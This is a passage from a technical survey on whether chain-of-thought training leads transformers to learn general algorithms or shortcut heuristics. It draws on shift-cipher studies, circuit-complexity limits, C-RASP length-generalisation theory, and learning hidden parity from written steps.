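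### From success to "algorithm"

A high score on new problems supports an algorithm only if a bag of heuristics would have scored lower. A bag of heuristics can also score high when the training data already cover the test cases. When Hu and colleagues split their sums at random, GPT-2 got 100% on the test sums. Almost every test sum had close neighbours in training, so this score is as consistent with rules based on similar cases as with addition. The held-out square removed those neighbours, so the two hypotheses predicted different results.

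Another possibility is that the model has already seen the test. *The Generalization Spectrum* deliberately trains models on the test problems and then tests them on altered versions. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning made models less likely to choose the wrong algorithm on the original problems. When the researchers rewrote the problems' stories, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of that gain. A test in the original wording would not have shown that much of the supervised models' improvement came from recognising the original statement.

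The shift may also be too small to reveal a failure to generalize. If Yang and colleagues had stopped at 1.25 times the training limit, their model's 79% might have looked like a decent result with some errors. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network to interpret made-up languages and reported that it could combine words systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines that network and finds failures on the original language and on versions with small changes to the rules.

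To judge whether a shift is large enough, one can write down the best shortcut one can think of and calculate its score on the test. For example, the rule that checks only the next three columns to the right for a carry gets nearly all random four-digit sums right. It fails on every four-digit sum in which the units produce a carry and the other three columns each add up to 9, so a hundred sums of that kind would expose it. This method works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and a model may have learned a different one.

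### A cipher that separates common from simple

Problems that are common in training text are often simple as well, so success on them fits both hypotheses. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found a task in which the most common problems are not the simplest. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Shift 1 is the simplest, because decoding each letter takes one step back. Shift 13 is the hardest, because each letter is 13 steps away in either direction. It is also by far the most common in web text, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

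Each hypothesis predicts a different curve of accuracy against shift. A model that executes the algorithm perfectly scores 100% at every shift. If execution is noisy, accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, then rises again near shift 25, which takes only one step forward. Memorised patterns produce a peak at shift 13. If the model is biased towards likely text, it is also more accurate when the decoded answer is a common word.

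Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 seven-letter strings to decode at all 25 shifts. The correct answers ranged from common words to nonsense, and they sorted these into five groups by the probability an older model, GPT-2, assigned them. They took the frequency of each shift from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored zero at most shifts. With a prompt that made it decode one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

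With the letter-by-letter prompt, accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at 13, and rose again from 20 to 25. The rise towards 25 is good evidence for a noisy procedure, because shift 25 is simple but uncommon. High accuracy at shift 1 is less informative, because that shift is both simple and common. The jump at 13 suggests memorisation, since that shift requires the most steps.

The results for shifts 4 and 13 show where the memorised patterns come in. The table gives the share of 100 strings for which GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in its trace, and the share for which its final answer was right:

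| | Shift 4, likely answer | Shift 4, unlikely answer | Shift 13, likely answer | Shift 13, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters in the trace right | 26% | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| Final answer right | 53% | 8% | 70% | 26% |

The traces were somewhat worse at shift 13 than at shift 4, as expected from a noisy procedure, though 100 strings per group are too few to be sure of such a small difference. The final answers, however, were clearly better at shift 13. For likely words at that shift, GPT-4 gave the right answer after a faulty trace 55 times out of 100. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could reach the answer in two ways, either from the letters it had written out or directly from the coded word.

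Prabhakar and colleagues ran a regression on GPT-4's results and found that the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a significant effect. They conclude that the model combined noisy step-by-step reasoning with memorised patterns. They prompted the model rather than training it, so the study provides little evidence about chain-of-thought training.

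These accuracies are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It decoded shift 13 better than shift 12 when the answer was a less likely word, but about equally well when the answer was very likely, so a test using only very likely words would have missed the difference.

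The number of tokens o1 used was another sign of difficulty. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letter of each word, but it wrote a far longer trace when using the second letter, which is the rarer task.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests automatically written instructions on tasks that include shift ciphers, using models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The instructions helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. This fits the earlier finding that rare shifts are harder, but these models, too, are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

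### A test protocol

A test of whether chain-of-thought training teaches an algorithm could work as follows, with addition as the example.

1. Train models from scratch on sums of up to 20 digits in which no carry passes through more than three columns. Include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, because otherwise a model might fail for lack of a single fact.
2. Hold out two sets of problems: sums of up to 20 digits with much longer carry chains, and sums of 21 to 60 digits. The held-out carries test the method without bringing in new positions.
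3. Train direct-answer models on the same problems. Without them, nobody can tell whether a good result came from the traces or from the choice of problems.
4. Use at least two position encodings and ten or more random seeds for each kind of model, and report every run. The ten models of Zhou and colleagues were all perfect within the training range but varied widely on longer sums. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if any one model solves it, which is the right standard for whether training can find a solution but not for whether it usually does.
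5. Score each step by whether it follows correctly from the text before it, even if that text contains a mistake. Score the final answer separately, since GPT-4 often reached the right word after a faulty trace.
6. Take steps that the model gets right and change parts of the text that should not affect them. Yang and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, a model that has found a shortcut simpler than the true rule for a subproblem will get some familiar subproblem wrong when it appears alone.

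The algorithm hypothesis would be hard to defend if per-step accuracy dropped on the long carry chains at familiar lengths, or if correct steps became wrong when irrelevant text changed. A drop that appeared only beyond 20 digits, and only with some encodings, would be much weaker evidence against it.

If per-step accuracy held steady on both held-out sets in most seeds, that would count against a bag of heuristics, especially if errors were no more frequent in long carry chains than elsewhere. If the direct-answer models did just as well, the models might have learned an algorithm, but not because of the traces. If final answers stayed right while the steps went wrong, the written procedure could not have produced those answers.

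## What written steps let a transformer compute, and whether the gain extends to longer inputs

For some problems, a transformer that answers immediately will probably fail on long enough inputs however it is trained, because no setting of its weights works for every length. Writing out intermediate steps, called a trace, removes this limit, but the proofs show only that suitable weights exist. According to more recent theory, whether training on short traces produces weights that also work on long ones depends on the format of the traces.

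### The limit on immediate answers

The constant-depth adder computes every carry at the same time, using AND and OR gates. Circuits for the class TC0 can also use NOT gates and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³.

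A transformer that writes no trace can solve only problems in TC0. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, theorists prove this by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit and connecting the circuits. Attention is the hard part because it averages over all n positions, but majority gates can compute an average in constant depth. The number of layers does not depend on the input length, so the depth of the whole circuit doesn't either. The proof assumes the network stores each number with about log n bits, enough to count the positions. With a constant number of bits, the network can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that allows no majority gates and does not include parity.

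Parity is in TC0 because a circuit can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, regardless of the order of the digits. Order does matter when five objects sit in boxes A to E and the input is a list of swaps. If we swap the contents of A and B and then those of B and C, the object that started in A ends up in C, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in B.

Theorists call this the S5 problem, after the group of 120 permutations of five objects. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* relies on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that the S5 problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could track five objects, they could solve every problem in NC1.

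Most theorists doubt that TC0 circuits can solve the S5 problem at every length, but nobody has proved that they can't. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026 it was not even known whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that a transformer can't solve the S5 problem at every length when it answers immediately therefore rests on a conjecture.

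### How a trace adds serial steps

When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and process it through all its layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses this to prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, however deep the circuit is. Each token is the output of one gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feedforward network computes the gate's output.

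The same paper tested this on the S5 problem with shallow transformers. Without a trace, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as random guessing among five objects. Models that wrote the combined permutation after each step learned the task. Other models were trained to output the same intermediate results, but computed each one directly from the input without reading the earlier ones. They did not solve the task well, so the extra information in the training data cannot explain the gain. The researchers trained a separate model for each input length, so the experiment did not test models on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

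The proof has a similar restriction. The position vectors contain the circuit for one input length, so a different length may need a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this restriction by simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

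For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The tape itself does not appear in the trace, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head:

1. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position.
2. It finds the last time the head was at that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

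Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps of its own. They assume small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar result for ordinary softmax attention and low-precision numbers, but the networks must grow with the logarithm of the running time.

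The number of written steps determines how much a trace adds. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the trace adds little, because a circuit can try all possible traces at once. For a 1,000-digit input, a trace of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length, transformers can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including S5. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and others with an earlier result for one modular arithmetic problem, which transformers probably can't solve without a trace.

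### Shallow imitations of a step-by-step machine

A transformer without a trace can still get the S5 problem right at one particular length. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines with a fixed number of states, called finite automata. If qₜ is the state after t inputs and σₜ is the latest input, the machine follows a rule of the form

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

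For parity, the state is "even" or "odd", and for five objects, it is one of their 120 possible arrangements. Applying the rule once per input takes T steps for T inputs. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with log T, where T is the input length. For example, an automaton can track the order of objects as they are swapped. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to a single permutation, so a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one permutation remains. A hundred swaps shrink to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1 permutation, which takes seven rounds instead of a hundred steps. Many automata have shortcuts of constant depth, including the one that tracks four objects, but the one that tracks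 five has no constant-depth shortcut unless TC0 equals NC1.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to give the state of an automaton after every input, without a written trace. They used 19 automata and random sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs at a suitable depth got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. On the S5 problem, the accuracy of the best run at each depth rose from 20% with four layers to 52% with eight, 97% with twelve and 99.9% with sixteen. These results are compatible with the TC0 limit, because that limit applies when the input grows but the depth stays fixed.

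The solutions failed on other kinds of input. For parity, a shallow network can add up the 1s and then look up whether the total is odd, but it must learn the right answer for each total during training. A random string of 100 digits has more than 65 ones only about once in 1,000, so the training data contains few examples of such totals. The trained models became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from one half, even when string length stayed the same. They also failed on longer strings. Shifting the positions at random during training reduced these failures but did not eliminate them, so untrained positions were only part of the cause.

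A shallow solution need not fail this way, because a network that computed "odd" correctly for every total would be exact at all lengths. The failures came from cases that training had left out. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the states and biased their attention towards recent tokens, the models stayed perfectly accurate on both unusual and longer strings. This is good evidence that traces can lead a model to learn the step-by-step rule. But the attention bias may have contributed much of the gain, because the next state depends only on the latest state and one input.

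### C-RASP and the idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies which solutions extend to longer inputs by replacing real training with an idealised learner. The learner receives every input up to length n. Among the transformers in a restricted class that get all these inputs right, it picks the simplest by a fixed measure. Within this class, the effect of one position on another can depend only on the distance between them and must vanish beyond some distance. Attention based on content can still reach any distance.

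The learner generalises in length on a problem if its choice is also right on longer inputs once n is large enough. The paper proves that this happens for every problem with a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check whether a token is a particular symbol, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". An extended version can also look at nearby tokens. To check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a program needs one comparison:

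count(1) > count(0).

No C-RASP program can compute parity without a written trace, because the language has no operation for checking whether a count is odd. In the paper's experiments, ordinary transformers tended to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on those that don't, which supports using the language to predict where transformers will generalise.

The guarantee does not specify how large n has to be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives an explicit training length for a subclass of C-RASP programs, but this length can grow exponentially with the number of attention heads the program needs.

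### The finite-alphabet theorem

C-RASP can also describe traces if the program chooses each next token from the input and the trace so far. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that such programs can carry out any computation when the input is a single letter repeated some number of times. They can't do this for arbitrary inputs, since no such program recognises palindromes, for example.

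In April 2026, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues proved a stronger limit in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. If a program in extended C-RASP solves a problem by writing a trace in a fixed, finite alphabet, then the problem is in TC0, however long the trace is.

In the proof, Alice has the input and Bob has to write the trace. The program reads the input only through counts and nearby tokens, so Alice only has to send Bob the values of the counts at the last few positions. Bob can then write the whole trace without seeing the input. If the program needed three counts and the input had 100 tokens, Alice could send at most 101³ different messages, or about a million. In general, the number of possible messages grows only polynomially with the input length, so a constant-depth circuit can compute Alice's message and look up Bob's final answer in a table.

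The theorem is weaker than it may sound because each input length has its own table, and the proof does not require the circuits to be uniform. Non-uniform TC0 even includes a version of the halting problem in which the input is one repeated letter and the number of repetitions encodes a program. The theorem is therefore consistent with Jiang and colleagues' result for one-letter inputs. A C-RASP trace can do any amount of serial computation, but only on a short summary of the input.

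Kraus and colleagues derive a corollary about learning problems outside TC0. For any such problem and any trace format with a finite alphabet, there is a function f such that, for infinitely many n, the idealised learner trained up to length n makes a mistake on some input of length at most f(n). The corollary does not imply failure at every longer length, or even at twice the training length, because f might grow very quickly.

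The corollary depends on several assumptions:

- The alphabet stays the same as the problems grow.
- The transformer has either no position encoding or a separate vector for each position. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary encoding and ALiBi, because other researchers have shown that C-RASP can express transformers that use them.
- The idealised learner stands in for gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights in real training. Real training might do better or worse.
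- When we apply the corollary to the S5 problem, we also have to assume that S5 lies outside TC0.

A problem being in TC0 also doesn't guarantee that it has a trace that generalises. Recognising palindromes is in TC0, because a circuit can compare every symbol with its mirror image at the same time, but it has no C-RASP trace.

### A parity trace that needs only counts

Parity is in TC0 and does have a C-RASP trace. Kraus and colleagues' program writes E for even, then alternates between O and E until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For the input 1101, which has three 1s, it proceeds as follows:

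| Trace so far | Letters written | Comparison with the three 1s | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | not started | E |
| E | 1 | 1 ≤ 3, so switch | O |
| E O | 2 | 2 ≤ 3, so switch | E |
| E O E | 3 | 3 ≤ 3, so switch | O |
| E O E O | 4 | 4 = 3 + 1, so stop | separator |

After the separator, the program copies the last letter, O, as its answer. Each step uses only two counts and the letter just written, so the same rule works for strings of any length.

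A more obvious trace gives the running result after every digit, which for 1101 is O E E O. To write the hundredth letter, a model has to find the hundredth digit of the input. This requires locating a particular position instead of comparing totals, though the rule sounds just as simple to a person.

### Repeated copying and the latest value

A simulation of a Turing machine has to return to particular cells of the tape, which C-RASP programs have trouble finding. Copying a string shows why. In 4 7 1 4 7 2, the digits 4 7 are followed once by 1 and once by 2, so a model that has just copied 4 7 can't determine the next digit from those two alone. It could use more of the preceding tokens, but longer strings can contain longer repeats, so no fixed number of tokens is always enough.

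Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving each position a unique marker, called a signpost. The string becomes 4 p1, 7 p2, 1 p3, 4 p4, 7 p5, 2 p6. After copying 7 p5, the model only has to find p6. Zhou and colleagues used letters to label matching digits in addition. These letters work the same way, and the theory offers a reason why they helped.

Longer inputs need more markers, so the alphabet is no longer finite. Training starts the numbering at a random point so that the model also sees markers that short problems would not normally use. One short problem might use p1 to p30 and another p41 to p70. The model only has to learn whether two markers match or are neighbours, not a separate rule for p41. A real model has a maximum input length in tokens, and half that many markers are enough because every marker follows another token.

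Even with markers, the model needs a way to find a cell's latest value. Suppose cell p5 starts as 0 and the machine changes it to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again. If the trace records only the new values, a search for p5 finds 1, 0 and 1, and the model has to pick the most recent. That record can be arbitrarily far back, so looking at nearby tokens isn't enough.

The remedy is to record each change together with the old value: 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The model can then calculate a balance for each symbol s:

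balance(s) = (1 if the cell started as s, otherwise 0) + changes into s − changes out of s.

The balance for 1 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the balance for 0 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The current symbol is always the one with a balance of 1, whatever the order of the records. Kraus and colleagues prove that every problem an algorithm can solve has a trace, using both markers and value changes, that lets an idealised learner generalise to longer inputs. For a machine with one tape, each step takes four tokens.

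Jiang and colleagues also removed the limit, but with specially designed relative position encodings. Developers have not used these encodings in language models. The traces may also be much longer, because they simulate a machine that has only counters.

### How far the remedies helped

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch on parity, true-or-false formulas and the S5 problem. In the main experiments, they trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60.

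For parity, models that recorded only changes generalised robustly to twice the training length, while models that wrote the running result after every digit failed. Markers clearly improved results for formulas. For S5, models with markers generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, or roughly 51 swaps, and adding value changes improved the results more.

To check the reasons, the researchers used a version of the S5 task with only two kinds of object and classified the first mistake in each trace. Because the same objects keep recurring in the trace, it is harder to find the right one when updating a box. Markers greatly reduced copying errors, but at longer lengths the models often updated the contents of the boxes wrongly. These update errors stayed rare when the traces recorded value changes. Each remedy reduced the type of error it was meant to reduce, which is better evidence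 for the two obstacles than the overall scores are.

The size of the gains is less certain. Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven random seeds for each format, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer problems, so the results show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. In the S5 experiments, the models with markers also trained on shuffled lists of swaps, and their training gave extra weight to the marker tokens. Models trained on up to 50 swaps generalised weakly, and only one seed with both remedies generalised. The researchers suspect these models needed more training.

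### What a trace makes possible and what training can extend

Some weights let a model solve the S5 problem at every length by listing the contents of the boxes after each swap. But if S5 lies outside TC0, the idealised learner will not reliably find those weights when trained on such traces. It will pick a model that solves every training problem but fails on some longer problems. Such a model has learned a shortcut, even though its traces on short problems follow the step-by-step procedure exactly.

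A model may also fail a length test because its trace format requires it to copy repeated text or find the latest value, which a different format might avoid. An experiment with one trace format therefore can't establish what chain-of-thought training teaches in general. The theory doesn't rule out a benefit at lengths seen in training, since written steps can make a rule easier to learn from limited examples.

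Models that compute serially without writing out their steps can also become unreliable on longer problems. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers many times before it answers, so it gains depth without writing anything. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two designs to follow chains of relations between entities, using inputs of up to 12 tokens. Both reused the same computation on longer chains. On inputs of 20 tokens, one design still got the fourteenth step right about 94% of the time. At greater depths both became unreliable, as their internal record of the current entity degraded and they rarely corrected errors.

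## Why training on written steps can make a general rule easier to learn

Even when suitable weights exist, training still has to find them, and traces can make that much easier.

A model trained to answer directly has to learn to get from 7 × 46 to 322 in one step. A model that writes out its steps can work out 7 × 6 = 42, 7 × 4 = 28, 28 × 10 = 280 and 280 + 42 = 322. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a similar multiplication as an example. With a rule for breaking problems down, a model could train only on one-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions, and still solve larger products.

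The argument has four premises:

1. The trace splits one hard mapping, from problem to answer, into steps that are each easy to learn.
2. The same network takes every step, so practice on one step helps with the others.
3. The training data cover every kind of step that a new problem needs.
4. Each state contains all the information that the next step needs.

If all four conditions hold, the model only has to learn the step, and it can then solve new problems made of familiar steps. A model that instead learned heuristics linking whole problems to their answers might fail on those new problems.

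Traces also help expose shortcuts during training. Suppose a model using a shortcut gets the right answer to 99 problems in 100 but writes the right steps for only 90. On average, it takes 100 examples to detect the shortcut from answers alone, but only ten from traces. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a measure of this advantage and extends it to test problems from a different distribution.

### Parity with and without steps

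Ordinary parity depends on every bit in a string. In a harder version, the answer depends on only a fixed set of the bits, for example 32 out of 64. The learner sees inputs and answers but isn't told which positions matter.

There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64. Gradient descent can often search this many possibilities by gradually improving a partly correct guess, but a partly correct guess doesn't help with hidden parity, because any two different choices of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A model that has found 31 of the 32 positions still scores 50%.

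A trace can give the parity of two relevant bits at a time, then combine those results in pairs until one is left. This takes 31 steps for 32 relevant bits. There are 2,016 possible pairs of positions at the first step and 4,371 at the last. At each step, one pair predicts the result every time and every other pair is right half the time, so a few dozen examples are enough to identify the correct pair.

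Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that a simple recurrent network can learn hidden parity from such steps. The number of training updates grows polynomially with the input length, but exponentially if the network is trained only on answers. They also trained transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Without steps, a transformer had learned nothing about the 32-bit task after two million updates, but with steps it learned the task easily.

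The positive result for training on written steps covers every function that a computer can compute in polynomial time, provided the trace records enough steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone.

The examples contain enough information to learn parity, so the difficulty comes from the training method. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve systems of equations, finds the hidden positions quickly by comparing examples with one another. Wies and colleagues also note that their exponential bound applies to full gradient descent but not to the stochastic version, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parity from specially designed starting weights.

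Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn hidden parity in a single update when training supplies the correct steps. They then compared four ways of training on 64-bit inputs with 32 hidden positions. All four models computed intermediate values before answering, but they received different training signals:

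| What training scored | What the model read at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Its own earlier values | No better than guessing |
| Every step | Its own earlier values | Steps improved, but the answer did not |
| Every step | The correct earlier values | Solved |
| Every step | Its own earlier values, with a filter that blocked later steps until earlier ones were informative | Solved |

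The model in the first row could work in steps but did not learn to, so the trace did more here than add computation. The second row shows that scoring the steps may not be enough either, because early mistakes ruin the later steps.

In Kim and Suzuki's design, attention depends only on position, and each step has its own weights for choosing which two values to combine. Each model therefore learned 31 separate facts, such as "step 5 combines positions 12 and 40", rather than a rule for strings of every length. None of these facts would help with a longer string. The experiment supports the first premise, that splitting a problem makes it easier to learn, but it hardly tests whether a model reuses one rule.

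*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) gives a clearer example of reuse. A one-layer transformer was trained on a task called even pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. The same comparison can update parity by checking the running result against the next digit. Applied repeatedly in this way, the trained network solved parity without further training.

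### A bound on the error of the whole chain

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turned the argument into a bound on the error of a whole chain. Let T be the number of steps, counting the one that writes the answer, and let k be the number of tokens in each step. The training data contain n examples of each step, which need not come from the same problems. The derivation goes as follows:

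1. Let eᵢ be the probability that the model gets step i wrong when the state before it is correct. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, and the state before that step was still correct. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most e₁ + … + e_T. With 20 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, it is at most 2%, whether or not the errors are independent.
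2. Training reduces a loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the k tokens in a step. If the model prefers a wrong token, the correct one has a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, and the average for the step is at least (log 2)/k. If Rᵢ is the expected loss, or risk, at step i, it follows that eᵢ ≤ (k / log 2) Rᵢ.
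3. The bound caps the loss at a constant B, so even a completely wrong answer costs at most B. The risk on the whole task then satisfies

R_final ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + … + R_T).

The factor in front depends on k but not on T. The sum still grows as steps are added, and Liang and colleagues construct a task where this growth is unavoidable because every mistake affects the final answer.

The risks Rᵢ are averages over all possible examples, but training uses only n examples of each step. For one step, the gap between the risk and the average over those n examples is of order 1/√n, so T separate networks would have a total gap of order T/√n. But when a single network takes all the steps, all nT examples help to fit the same weights. The average gap per step shrinks to order 1/√(nT), so the total over T steps is of order √(T/n). With 100 steps and 10,000 examples of each, T/√n is 1, while √(T/n)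 is 0.1.

For a network that minimises its training loss, the full bound has the form

R_final ≤ (Bk / log 2) × [R₁\* + … + R_T\* + C√(T/n)].

Here Rᵢ\* is the risk at step i of the best single network of that design, and C depends mainly on the network's size. The last part, called the estimation term, is of order k√(T/n) once multiplied by the factor in front. It doubles with four times as many steps and halves with four times as many examples of each step. If the total number of examples is fixed, longer chains leave fewer examples per step, so the term grows in proportion to T.

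The bound is useful for seeing how errors grow, but not for predicting a real model's accuracy. C increases with the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand training examples, the right-hand side would almost certainly exceed B, the largest possible loss.

The bound also assumes that the steps are familiar even though the whole problem is new. If the training steps come from a different distribution, the bracket gains an extra term for each step, which depends on the largest difference in risk between the two distributions for any network of that design. Going from ten-digit to hundred-digit sums keeps the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, but adds new positions and longer text. The theorem does not guarantee that the extra terms stay small in that case, so it does not contradict the limits on length generalisation.

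The fourth premise, that the state is complete, affects the risks Rᵢ\*. Suppose a trace for 478 + 356 leaves out the carry from the units. The next step then has to add 7 and 5 without knowing whether to write 2 or 3. Training can't remove that uncertainty unless the model recomputes the carry from the original digits, and then the step is no longer simple. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on longer problems fell when they removed part of the state from the traces.

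### Fewer tokens to depend on

When a model adds two 20-digit numbers directly, the first digit of the answer can depend on all 40 input digits. If the model writes out the carries, each new digit depends on only three tokens (two digits and a carry). *Learning Minimal Contexts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds on this difference with its minimal-context hypothesis, which says that language models generalise by finding small sets of tokens that are enough to predict the next one. If each step needs few tokens, the model should be less likely to rely on others that match the answer only by chance.

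The researchers trained small language models from scratch on arithmetic and tested them on inputs entirely outside the training distribution. They varied whether training included traces, whether the prompt contained worked examples, how diverse the training data were, and how closely the input formats matched. They also used saliency, which estimates how strongly each input token affects the output.

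Models trained on traces relied on small, stable sets of tokens and generalised robustly. A uniform input format improved the results further, and the models did not need worked examples in the prompt. This supports the hypothesis, but saliency only shows which tokens influence a prediction. It doesn't show whether the model combines them by the right rule.

A step may depend on only a few tokens, but the model still has access to the rest of the trace and can misuse it. Yang and colleagues' models, for example, copied irrelevant earlier values.

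Another way to measure simplicity is to limit how freely training can change the weights. A task's intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training can still reach a given accuracy. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several styles of trace on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found that styles with lower intrinsic dimensionality generalised better.

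This fits the idea that a good trace lets the model learn a shorter rule. But the evidence is a correlation across styles, and the measure describes how training changes a model, not the procedure the model runs afterwards.

### The jump from memorising to generalising

Small networks sometimes fit their training data long before their performance on new problems suddenly improves, a pattern called grokking. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) studied how training on written reasoning steps changes when this improvement happens.

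They invented a set of facts about 1,000 entities, such as each one's height or its relations to others. A 12-layer transformer saw all the individual facts in training, but the problems that combined facts involved only 90% of the entities. The test problems used the other 10%, so a model could not answer them by recalling similar problems about the same entities. After up to 200,000 updates, every model scored 100% in distribution, but their accuracy on the held-out entities differed widely:

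| Task | With traces | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities (partial credit) | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four entities (partial credit) | 83% | 4% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Pengmei and colleagues fitted the accuracy after t updates with the curve

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−a (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))),

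where L is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, a is its steepness, and t₀ is the point at which accuracy reaches half of L. For sorting with traces, t₀ was about 55,000 updates for three entities, 85,000 for four and 118,000 for five. With less than a third as many combined problems in training, the jumps came later, at 86,000, 148,000 and 200,000 updates. On chains of two relations, models with traces generalised within 3,000 updates.

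The researchers compare a trace to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by replacing one high energy barrier with smaller ones. The analogy matches the decomposition argument, but they did not derive it from how transformers learn. The experiments also can't always show whether traces make learning possible or only make it faster. The direct-answer models did not learn to sort well within 200,000 updates, and nobody knows whether they would have with more training.

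In the last task in the table, one step remained hard. The models could usually list the entities that met each condition, with 93% of intermediate steps correct for two conditions, but they failed to find the entity that appeared on both lists. Several other trace formats did not help. The traces had split off the easy part of the problem and left the hard part as a single step, so the first premise did not hold.

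Partway through training on comparison and sorting, the models often gave a correct answer after a wrong trace. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models had found a shortcut to the answer before learning to follow the steps. Some of the mismatch may come from strict scoring, which counted steps in the wrong order as errors. The mismatch disappeared with further training, so whether a researcher concludes that a model has learned the intended procedure could depend on when they test it.

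### Malach's theorem and who deserves the credit

If a model learns from traces that someone else wrote, the writer, rather than the model, may deserve credit for the algorithm. A theorem in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) makes this objection precise.

Malach considers a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer. It scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far and writes the one with the highest score. Without a trace, such a model can't even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. With one intermediate token, it can:

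- write a = 1 if x + y ≥ 2, and otherwise a = 0;
- write the answer 1 if x + y − 2a ≥ 1, and otherwise 0.

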